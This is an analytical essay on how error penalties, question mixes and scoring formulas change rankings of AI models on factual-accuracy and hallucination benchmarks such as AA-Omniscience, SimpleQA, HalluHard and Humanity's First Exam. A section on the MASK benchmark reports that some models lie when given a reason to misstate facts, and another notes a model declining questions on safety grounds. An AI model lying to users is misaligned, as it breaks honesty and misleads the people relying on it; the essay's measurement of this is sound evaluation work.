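Most published comparisons of models' factual accuracy report counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but no credences. Choosing a score then mostly means choosing the error penalty k, the number of points lost for a wrong answer. Readers can use the published counts to work out which values of k put one model ahead of another.

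### The penalty at which two models tie

If a model answers a share c of the questions correctly and a share w wrongly, its score is c − kw. Two models tie when c₁ − kw₁ = c₂ − kw₂, which gives

k = (c₁ − c₂)/(w₁ − w₂).

The model with more right answers and more wrong ones leads when the penalty k is below this value, and the more cautious model leads when k is above it. If one model has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the formula gives a negative number. A penalty can't be negative, so that model leads at every k.

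In OpenAI's announcement of their paper on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone, which sets the penalty for a wrong answer, k, at 0, puts o4-mini first. The models tie at k = (24 − 22)/(75 − 26), or about 0.04. In every hundred questions, o4-mini got two more right and 49 more wrong, so it leads only for someone who would accept about 25 errors to gain one more right answer. The published shares are whole percentages, but rounding can't move the tie above 0.07.

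At k = 1, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A program that declined every question would score 0 and beat both. It would outscore any model once k exceeded that model's c/w, which is 0.32 for o4-mini and 0.85 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

SimpleQA's F-score is also higher for the newer model, 30% to 24%, but its effective penalty for wrong answers isn't fixed and increases with a model's score. The F-score equals 2c/(1 + c + w), where c and w are the fractions of questions answered correctly and incorrectly. One more answer raises it, on average, if the chance of that answer being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.30 therefore gains by answering when its chance of being right is above 15%, while a model with an F-score of 0.80 gains only when that chance is above 40%.

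### How AA-Omniscience grades answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one of the most detailed rankings of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were too easy or ambiguous. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, and models must answer from memory, without searching the web.

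The prompt tells the model to give only the answer and to make clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This implies that k is above zero but does not give its size. A model could follow the instruction whether it answers when it is 10% sure or only when it is 90% sure.

A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The boundaries between grades are sometimes debatable. In one example given to the grader, a model writes that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, but the response counts as not attempted, so it scores the same as a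 blank response.

Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. Artificial Analysis has since changed graders, most recently in August 2026. It reported that this update, which also covered other tests, moved most models by less than a point on its overall index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Three formulas turn the grades into scores. If c and w are the shares of all questions that a model gets right and wrong, they are:

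- Accuracy: c.
- Hallucination rate: w/(1 − c), the wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct.
- Net score, originally called the Omniscience Index: 100 × (c − w), which sets k at 1. Partial answers and abstentions both earn 0.

Any two of these figures determine c and w, and with them the score at any other penalty.

### Results from November 2025 to November 2026

The table shows four models at the launch in November 2025. The shares of wrong answers, and every net score except Claude 4.1 Opus's, are calculated from the rounded figures that Jackson and colleagues report.

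| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |

Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), ranked a different model first on each measure: Claude 4.1 Opus for net score, Grok 4 for accuracy and Claude 4.5 Haiku for lowest hallucination rate. Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.4 of the credit for a correct one. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5 made about ten more errors per hundred questions, so it ranks below Grok 4 under any substantial penalty.

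The leaders have changed several times since then. The April 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* again had three leaders, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on net score, GPT-5.5 on accuracy and Grok 4.20 on hallucination rate. In August, Claude Fable 5 led on both net score and accuracy. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first on net score, 44 to 43, and Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy.

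In October the company released a new 3,000-question version of the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected some others and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

On 1 November 2026, a different model again led each of three measures on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%). Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, and Fable 5.1's net score was 46.

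These figures are enough to find where Carbon and Fable 5.1 change places. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22%. For Carbon, w = 0.11 × (1 − c) and c − w = 0.54. Together these give 1.11c = 0.65, so Carbon was right on 58.6% of the questions and wrong on 4.6%. The tie is therefore at

k = (68 − 58.6)/(22 − 4.6) = 0.54.

The leaderboard rounds its figures, so the true value could be between about 0.48 and 0.60. Fable 5.1 is ahead for someone who wants an answer whenever it has at least a 35% chance of being right, and Carbon is ahead for anyone who requires a higher chance.

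Jackson and colleagues suggested that a future version of the net score might subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. That change would eliminate Carbon's eight-point lead. Fable 5.1 would score 57.0 and Carbon 56.3, a difference too small to rank them using rounded figures.

Argon's low hallucination rate would put it first only under a heavy penalty. Its net score was at most 46, the third-place model's score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Based on the rounded figures, it could overtake Carbon only at a penalty of about 4 or more, which suits someone who wants answers only when they are at least 80% likely to be right.

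A later edition of the leaderboard includes Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on both net score, with 67, and accuracy, with 79%, so it was wrong on 12% of the questions. It had more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Fable 5.1, so it scores higher at every penalty. Whether it ranks above Carbon still depends on k. The two tie near k = 2.7, but because of rounding, the tie could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.3.

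Artificial Analysis combines the counts in two ways. The benchmark's headline figure is the net score, which ranges from −100 to 100. The company's overall index of model ability instead uses accuracy, weighted at 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate, weighted at 5%. A model that declined every question would have a net score of 0 but would get 5 of the 15 index points available from this benchmark.

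### Models that rarely answer

Only three of the 36 models in the launch paper had net scores above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation of the metric but note that no real model behaved that way. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

The questions were hard, and at k = 1 an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Most models answered many questions where this was not the case, and a user who lost as much from an error as they gained from a right answer would have done better without these models. By November 2026 the leading models scored well above a model that always abstains, which overtakes Carbon only at a penalty of about 13.

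In the August 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Of the questions it failed to get right, it answered about 1% wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest. A model can achieve this rate while getting almost no questions right. For example, if it declines 98 questions out of 100, gets one right and gets one wrong, its hallucination rate is 1/99, or about 1%, even though half of its answers are false.

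Kalai and colleagues explain why caution may be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question about the language, but a model with some knowledge has to assess whether it has enough to answer each question.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 50, which gives it a rate of 10/60, or 17%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined and makes no new mistakes, its rate rises to 10/40, or 25%. On the leaderboard, Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to 12% of the questions, down from 22% for Fable 5.1, but its hallucination rate fell only from 69% to 57%, because it also answered more questions correctly, leaving fewer in the denominator.

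The hallucination rate is a poor guide to how far a model's statements match the facts. For that, a user needs the share of answers that are wrong, w/(c + w), which is about 7% for Carbon, 13% for Fable 5.2 and 24% for Fable 5.1. A defender of the hallucination rate can say that it is meant to measure what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Someone who wants a model to look things up in those cases has good reason to care about this.

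Before AA-Omniscience existed, evaluators had already encountered the problem of a model that never answers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions that tempt people and models to repeat popular misconceptions. Under its scoring, a response is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "no comment" to every question would have scored 100%. The human tested scored 94%, and the best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, scored 58%.

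Lin and colleagues therefore also reported the share of responses that were both true and informative. It was 87% for the human and 21% for GPT-3, and would have been 0% for the model that always answered "no comment". If informative truths count as right answers and falsehoods as wrong ones, the human was right 87% of the time and wrong 6%, while GPT-3 was right 21% of the time and wrong 42%, so the human leads GPT-3 at every penalty. The human leads the "no comment" model only if the penalty k is below 87/6, or 14.5. Reporting two figures avoided choosing a penalty, but it left no single ranking by truthfulness.

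Models sometimes abstain for safety reasons, even when they may know the answer. Claude Fable 5 declined certain questions on these grounds, and Anthropic could pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions, and counted the older model's answers toward Fable 5's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when the older model's answers were included, but scored 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure shows how often Fable 5 would have been right if it had answered every question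 itself.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators tell models the penalty for wrong answers in advance. Each question would come with a confidence target t and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering would raise the expected score only when confidence exceeds t. The penalty would be 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9.

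The first version of their paper misprints the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a target of two thirds. The penalty has to match the target, or following the instructions can lower a model's score. With a penalty of 2, an answer that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1, so a model told to answer only when it is at least 75% confident would do worse by declining, which scores 0. With the correct penalty of 3, the expected score is −0.2, and the model does better by declining.

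Several exams, including the Indian engineering and medical entrance tests and older versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers and explained the marking in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues argue that an unstated penalty is unfair to models in the same way that it is unfair to students. If the confidence threshold for answering is unstated, a model's score also depends partly on whether its usual caution happens to suit the evaluator's formula, and not only on what it knows. They conclude that no model can then be best in general unless it is always right.

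That conclusion is about all possible penalties and rivals, but in a particular pair, such as Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1, one model can still lead at every k. The table applies several penalties to the answers that three models gave under AA-Omniscience's vague instruction. A model that always abstained would score 0 in every row.

| Confidence target t | Penalty k | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
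|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 | 79 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 56 | 57 | 73 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 54 | 46 | 67 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 45 | 2 | 43 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 18 | −130 | −29 |

The last rows may be unfair to Fable 5.2, which answered about 91% of the questions, while Carbon fully answered only about 63%. If Fable 5.2 had been told that each error would lose 9 points, it might have withheld its more doubtful answers. To match Carbon's share of errors, it would have had to withhold 7.4 wrong answers per hundred questions. It could also have withheld up to 20.4 right answers and still matched Carbon's share of right ones. So Fable 5.2 would do at least as well as Carbon at every penalty if it could pick out 28 answers per hundred questions of which at least 27% were wrong, about twice its overall error rate. The published counts don't show whether it could, because they record each model at only one level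 of caution. Testing models with several stated targets would show this, provided that they adjust their answers to a stated penalty, which would need to be tested.

A model has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration if, for every target, it answers when its chance of being right is above the target and declines otherwise. Evaluators can check this by comparing right and wrong answers across targets, without asking the model for a probability. The results would resemble a Murphy diagram, with one score for each target.

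If two models' scores cross as the target changes, a single ranking requires combining the targets, and the result can depend on how they are combined. Averaging the table's scores at targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 puts Carbon well ahead of Fable 5.2, 39 to 27, but this average depends heavily on the largest penalty. An evaluator could instead have a right answer gain 1 − t points and a wrong one lose t points at each target t, as in the threshold losses behind the Brier score. The best decision at each target stays the same, but the averages become 13.8 for Fable 5.2 and 13.3 for Carbon, a gap that rounding could reverse.

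Kalai and colleagues also recommend adding confidence targets to the main benchmarks instead of creating more tests of hallucination. They argue that developers train models to do well on the most prominent tests, and that a few specialized ones won't outweigh many that reward guessing. They acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A date that is wrong by a day scores the same as one that is wrong by a century, and a hedged answer has to count as either an answer or an abstention.

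### Who sets the price of an error

The philosopher William James described the underlying choice in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He distinguished two aims of people who want knowledge, believing truths and avoiding errors. Believing everything could satisfy the first aim alone, and believing nothing could satisfy the second. James was answering W. K. Clifford, who had argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought this rule expressed a strong fear of being deceived, which reason alone does not require anyone to share.

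The error penalty sets how much avoiding error counts relative to finding truth, James's two aims. Accuracy sets the penalty at zero, so a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. TruthfulQA's first figure counts only errors, as if the penalty were infinite. AA-Omniscience sets it at 1, so a wrong answer cancels out a right one, and a model that is wrong in 49 of every 100 answers can still earn a positive score.

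James set limits on people's freedom to choose their own rate. He defended believing ahead of the evidence when a choice is important, can't wait and can't be settled by evidence. In science, he thought it was usually better to suspend judgement until the evidence arrives, because little is lost by waiting. The same is true of most benchmark questions about dates, names and figures, since a user who gets no answer can look it up. This supports a penalty for wrong answers that is well above zero, but not any particular number.

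James was also writing about what people may believe for themselves, whereas an evaluator's penalty applies to everyone who reads the ranking, including people with much more to lose from an error. Jackson and colleagues simply set the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one, and they considered lowering it because of where the always-abstaining model ranked. Under OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which Kalai and colleagues cite, indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. This rules out a penalty of zero but doesn't specify another value.

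The user has the best claim to set the penalty rate, because the user bears the consequences of a false answer. A pharmacist checking a dose and someone settling a bet about a film can reasonably want different models. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm in each case, but they consider this impractical for a shared benchmark because the harm varies with the question, the application and the people involved. They prefer somewhat arbitrary penalties that are openly stated.

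Evaluators can accommodate both views by publishing the shares of right and wrong answers alongside their preferred score. Readers can then apply their own penalty for wrong answers, as the tie between Carbon and Fable 5.1 shows. But an evaluator can't use a single score to tell all these readers which model is more truthful unless one model leads at every penalty they might reasonably choose.

### An advertised hallucination rate

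A company's choice of formula can also have legal consequences. On 18 September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI product summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data for this purpose. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. According to the announcement, an investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement included no fine.

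A rate of 1 in 100,000 means little without a definition of "severe" and a unit of counting. If each summary contains 50 statements, one severe falsehood per 100,000 statements is one per 2,000 summaries. A summary can also avoid falsehoods by leaving things out, much as a model can by declining to answer. A hallucination rate would not count a missing allergy as an error.

If Pieces advertises such a figure, the settlement requires it to disclose what the figure means and how the company calculated it. The settlement sets no formula or maximum rate, so the company can still choose its own measure.

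## Published rankings that change with the questions asked

Even when a company discloses its formula, its choice of questions alone can change which model comes first. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models made unsupported claims in several fields. The table uses its rates for two models with web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to show the average rate each would have on tests with different mixes of research and coding questions. Lower rates are better.

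| Share of coding questions | GPT-5.2-thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (all research) | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 34.2% | 29.3% |
| 80% | 23.2% | 29.1% |
| 100% | 15.8% | 29.0% |

The models tie when about 64% of the questions concern coding. A programmer and a research assistant could therefore accept the same formula and results and still choose different models.

A model that scores higher in every subject also scores higher overall, whatever the mix of subjects, provided the mix is the same for both models. Scores that count only attempted questions can break this condition. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Model P answers 20 easy questions, 19 of them correctly, and all the hard ones, 60 correctly. Model Q answers all the easy questions, 90 of them correctly, and 20 hard ones, 10 correctly. P has the higher share of right answers on easy questions (95%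 to 90%) and on hard ones (60% to 50%), but Q has the higher share overall (83% to 66%) because most of its answers were to easy questions. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can't happen with scores averaged over every question on the test, such as accuracy or AA-Omniscience's net score.

### Leaders in different fields

AA-Omniscience gives separate results for six domains. At its launch in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that the model with the highest net score depended on the domain. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Claude 4.1 Opus also had the best overall score, so a hospital choosing a model by overall score would not have chosen the leader in health.

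Weaker models varied by field too. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues advise users to choose a model by its results in the relevant field, but warn that the 600 questions they made public are too few for reliable results by field. Artificial Analysis still publishes a separate net score for each field, and for each programming language within software engineering.

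An overall score also reflects a judgement about how much each field matters. Jackson and colleagues chose domains with high economic value and growing use of language models. Someone who mostly asks about cooking or local history has little reason to weight the fields the same way.

### Answers with and without web search

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. After each answer, another language model writes a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. Fan and colleagues told the models to cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge looked up the sources, read the full text where it could, and marked a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. For coding, the judge marked a whole response as a hallucination if it contained an invented package, import or function.

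The table shows the hallucination rates for the same two models. The average gives each field equal weight.

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 44.8% | 35.6% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 84.0% | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 85.6% | 48.8% | 29.2% |
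| Coding | 32.2% | 25.7% | 15.8% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 60.0% | 38.2% | 30.2% |

Web search reversed the order of the two models in all four fields. GPT-5.2-thinking led in law, research and medicine without search, and Claude Opus 4.5 led in all three with it. In coding, Claude Opus 4.5 led without search and GPT-5.2-thinking led with it. The gap in law with search is too small to mean much, because the judge's rulings on whether a source supported a claim matched those of human annotators only about 88% of the time. The gaps in research and medicine are around 20 points.

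Part of Claude's advantage with search may come from the sources it chose. In the research field, the two models cited non-existent or incorrect sources at almost the same rate, 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and 7.0% for Claude. But the cited source failed to support the claim 51.6% of the time for GPT-5.2-thinking and 29.5% for Claude. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources and GPT more research papers, many of which were PDFs that the models could not open. A claim can be true even if the cited source does not support it, so the benchmark measures how well models support their claims, which is related to truthfulness but not the same as it.

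Reasoning effort and conversation length also affected the results. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% at high reasoning effort, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort level. Claude therefore did slightly better than GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, but much worse than GPT-5.2 at high effort. In the fields that required citations, models made more unsupported claims in later turns, partly because they repeated their own earlier mistakes. In coding they made fewer, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

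### Requiring a right answer every time

An evaluator can also ask the same question repeatedly and give credit only if the model never gets it wrong. Google DeepMind released such a test, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Some are text puzzles, and others concern an image, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved the original question without tools and five models, with four attempts each, had made at least one error on it. The exam therefore concentrates on questions that models are prone to get wrong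 and is not a sample of everyday use.

Each model answers every question six times. The main score for a family of four questions is the chance that four of the six attempts at each question, picked at random, would all be right. For a single question, this chance is 1 if the model was right all six times, 1/3 if it was right five times, 1/15 if it was right four times, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the chances for the four questions gives the family's score. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family has an ordinary accuracy of 96% but a score of 33%.

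| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Right every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads on both ordinary accuracy and the stricter score. The order of the 18 models in the main comparison is almost the same on both measures, although Rojas writes that the results "reshuffle" the ranking of dependable models. Only two neighbouring pairs change places, Carbon with Sol and Argon with Terra, and those differences are well within the margins of error. The stricter score widens the gaps between models much more than it changes their order. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on ordinary accuracy and by 29.4 on the stricter score.

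The order could change more for models with different patterns of error. Suppose an exam has 100 families. One model always fails the same question in each of 10 families and makes no other mistakes, so its ordinary accuracy is 97.5% and its strict score is 90%. A second model's only mistakes are on a single question in each of 48 families, which it fails, on average, one attempt in six. Its ordinary accuracy is higher, at 98%, but its strict score is 68%. The models actually tested had more similar patterns of error, and those with lower accuracy mostly had lower strict scores too.

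Reasoning effort had a larger effect on the order. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini 4 Neon by 92.4% to 85.8% when both use their highest tested settings, but Neon wins by 86.8% to 74.3% at low effort. Neon also has higher ordinary accuracy at low effort, 96.9% to 94.9%. A user who wants quick, cheap answers may therefore need a different ranking from one who uses the highest setting.

For some pairs of models, the ranking depends on the mix of subjects. GPT-6.2 Astra is first or equal first in all four of the exam's broad categories, so no reweighting of them would put another model ahead. But Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Hydrogen overall, 73.7% to 68.9%, even though Hydrogen leads in mathematics and algorithms, 93.3% to 83.3%. Fable 5.2's advantage comes from spatial questions and from visual ones, where it leads 62.4% to 47.9%. On a test with only mathematical and visual questions, Hydrogen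 would lead if more than about 59% were mathematical. People were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical ones, while the models showed the opposite pattern, so questions that look easy to people can be hard for models.

How refusals are scored affects the ranking less. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, and only Anthropic's models refused any questions. If refusals and technical failures counted as right answers, Claude Opus 5.5's score would rise by 4.4 points, but only three neighbouring pairs of models would swap places.

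### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is studying the consistency of AI models' answers over a longer period. The study's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes ten weeks in which the charity asked leading models the same questions every day. Its staff then assessed several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

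Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. But some models presented outdated figures or policies as current, and others gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied across the UK. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

This kind of variation can mislead anyone who tests models only once. If one model has a 90% chance of getting each of 22 questions right and another has an 80% chance, independently each time, the worse model would get more questions right on about one day in eight. Averaging over ten weeks would almost eliminate this risk. It would not remove errors that a model makes every day, such as repeating an old benefit rate, but those errors are part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

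In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity Full Fact says it wants to help the public assess "which AI tools they can trust". It judges answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance and the avoidance of misinformation. These aims can conflict. For example, a model that gives the same outdated figure every day is more consistent, but less timely and accurate, than one that switches to the new figure halfway through. Combining the five criteria into a single ranking would require weights for them, just as a ranking across subjects requires weights for the subjects.

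### Questions that give a model a reason to lie

On the MASK benchmark, which gives models a reason to misstate facts, models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but to lie more often. Ren and colleagues also give results for individual models, which show how far the ranking by accuracy differs from the ranking by honesty.

| Model | Accuracy of beliefs | Lied | Explicitly honest | Lied at least once in ten runs |
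|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% | 33.4% | 27.7% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 44.5% | 21.8% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 28.0% | 21.6% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.1% | 13.9% | 35.8% |

GPT-4o had more accurate beliefs than Llama 3.1 405B but lied much more often. The smallest model in the table, Llama 3.2 1B, had the least accurate beliefs and the lowest lying rate, but it was also explicitly honest least often. In 73% of cases it neither lied nor was explicitly honest, because it either avoided the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. A low lying rate, like a low hallucination rate, can therefore come from a lack of knowledge.

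These five models rank in the same order by how often they were explicitly honest as by accuracy, but this isn't true of all the models that Ren and colleagues tested. Grok 2 had accurate beliefs in 72.5% of cases but was explicitly honest in only 14.2%, while the much weaker Llama 2 7B had accurate beliefs in 33.6% and was explicitly honest in 27.5%. The negative correlation between computing power and honesty weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded cases in which a model had no belief. It disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied in any run.

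These complications also affect attempts to make models more honest. Ren and colleagues reduced lying in two older models by adding an instruction to be truthful and by adjusting the models' internal activity. They measured success by how much the lying rate fell, so a model that became more evasive would also have seemed to improve. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) later used the same benchmark to study adjustments to internal activity.

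### The same facts in different words

In all these cases, different questions tested different knowledge or behaviour. The philosopher David Miller showed in 1975 that a ranking can reverse even when two sets of questions concern exactly the same facts. *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (Fitelson, 2011) gives an example with two theories that predict the same two quantities, such as the speeds of two objects. From these speeds, we can calculate two more quantities: the second speed minus twice the first, and twice the second minus three times the first.

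| | First speed | Second speed | Second − 2 × first | 2 × second − 3 × first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |
| Theory 2 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Theory 2 is closer to the truth on both speeds, but theory 1 is closer on both of the new quantities. We can't dismiss the new quantities just because they are defined in terms of the speeds, since the speeds can also be defined in terms of them. If we call the new quantities a and b, the first speed is b − 2a and the second is 2b − 3a, so each pair contains all the information in the other.

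Fitelson applies the idea to Joyce's accuracy dominance argument for probabilism. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in X and 0.25 in not-X. The nearest coherent credences, 0.625 and 0.375, have a lower Brier penalty whether X is true or false. Fitelson then replaces the truth values of X and not-X with two new quantities. If the credences in X and not-X are x and y, the corresponding estimates of the new quantities are

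(x + y)/2 + (x + y)/(16(x − y)) and (x + y)/2 − (x + y)/(16(x − y)).

Substituting the truth values for x and y gives the true values of the new quantities, which are 9/16 and 7/16 if X is true, and 7/16 and 9/16 if X is false. The table shows the total squared errors.

| Credences in X and not-X | Truth values, X true | Truth values, X false | New quantities, X true | New quantities, X false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
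| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.813 | 0.063 | 0.156 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.781 | 0.070 | 0.195 |

In both cases, the coherent credences are better estimates of the truth values but worse estimates of the new quantities. Fitelson concludes that Joyce needs to explain what it means for a credence to be an estimate, and why estimating the truth values in one way doesn't commit someone to the corresponding estimates of the new quantities.

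In *What Language Dependence Problem?*, Pedersen and Glymour defend Joyce by arguing that Fitelson's theorem depends on nonlinear transformations of credences, which Joyce's theory, read charitably, would reject as invalid. Fitelson accepts that no linear transformation of Miller's simple kind produces the reversal in this example.

The numbers support the reply. Under Fitelson's formula, a credence of 0.625 in X becomes an estimate of 0.75 for a quantity that can only be 0.4375 or 0.5625. Someone who knows the possible values has no reason to make that estimate. With credences of 0.51 and 0.49, the formula gives an estimate of about 3.6, and with equal credences it gives no answer because it divides by zero. If an estimate is instead an average of the possible values weighted by probability, a credence of 0.625 gives an estimate of about 0.516. Fitelson points out that Joyce can't define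 estimates this way without assuming the laws of probability, which the argument is supposed to justify. But you don't need those laws to see that an estimate shouldn't be higher than every possible value.

### Redescription on a benchmark

The reply protects comparisons of credences against Fitelson's transformation, but it doesn't protect comparisons of plain answers against Miller's. Miller's transformation is linear, and a model that states both speeds is committed to whatever follows from them. The ranking in Miller's example reverses even if answers are marked right or wrong instead of by their distance from the truth, because only theory 2 gets one of the two speeds exactly right and only theory 1 gets one of the new quantities exactly right.

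The same reversal can occur with ordinary yes-or-no questions. Suppose regulators have approved two drugs. Model R answers that neither is approved, and model S answers that only the first is. On a test with one question about each drug's approval, R gets both questions wrong and S gets one right. A second test has one question about whether the two drugs have the same approval status and another about whether the second drug is approved. If each model's answers are consistent across the two tests, R gets the first question right and the second wrong, while S gets both wrong. The correct answers to either test determine the correct answers to the other.

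As described earlier, a model that is closer to the truth on every statement in a fixed list is guaranteed to score better on that list by every truth-directed measure. But another list that covers the same facts can favour the other model. This reversal can happen only when both models make mistakes, because a model that is consistent and right about all the facts stays right however an evaluator phrases the questions.

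A defender of ordinary benchmarks can say that people want to know whether a particular drug is approved and rarely ask whether two drugs have the same status. This is a good reason to prefer the test that asks about individual drugs, and it doesn't require a theory of which descriptions are more natural. But the ranking then depends on what people want to know, so an evaluator who relies on this argument needs evidence about the questions people ask.

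## Rankings of models that forecast real events

Benchmarks of known facts need an answer key, which can contain mistakes or end up in a model's training data. Forecasts of future events avoid both problems. If a model gives a probability that a team will win next week, the answer can't be in its training data, and the match result will later provide it. An evaluator can then apply the Brier and log scores directly to the model's probability.

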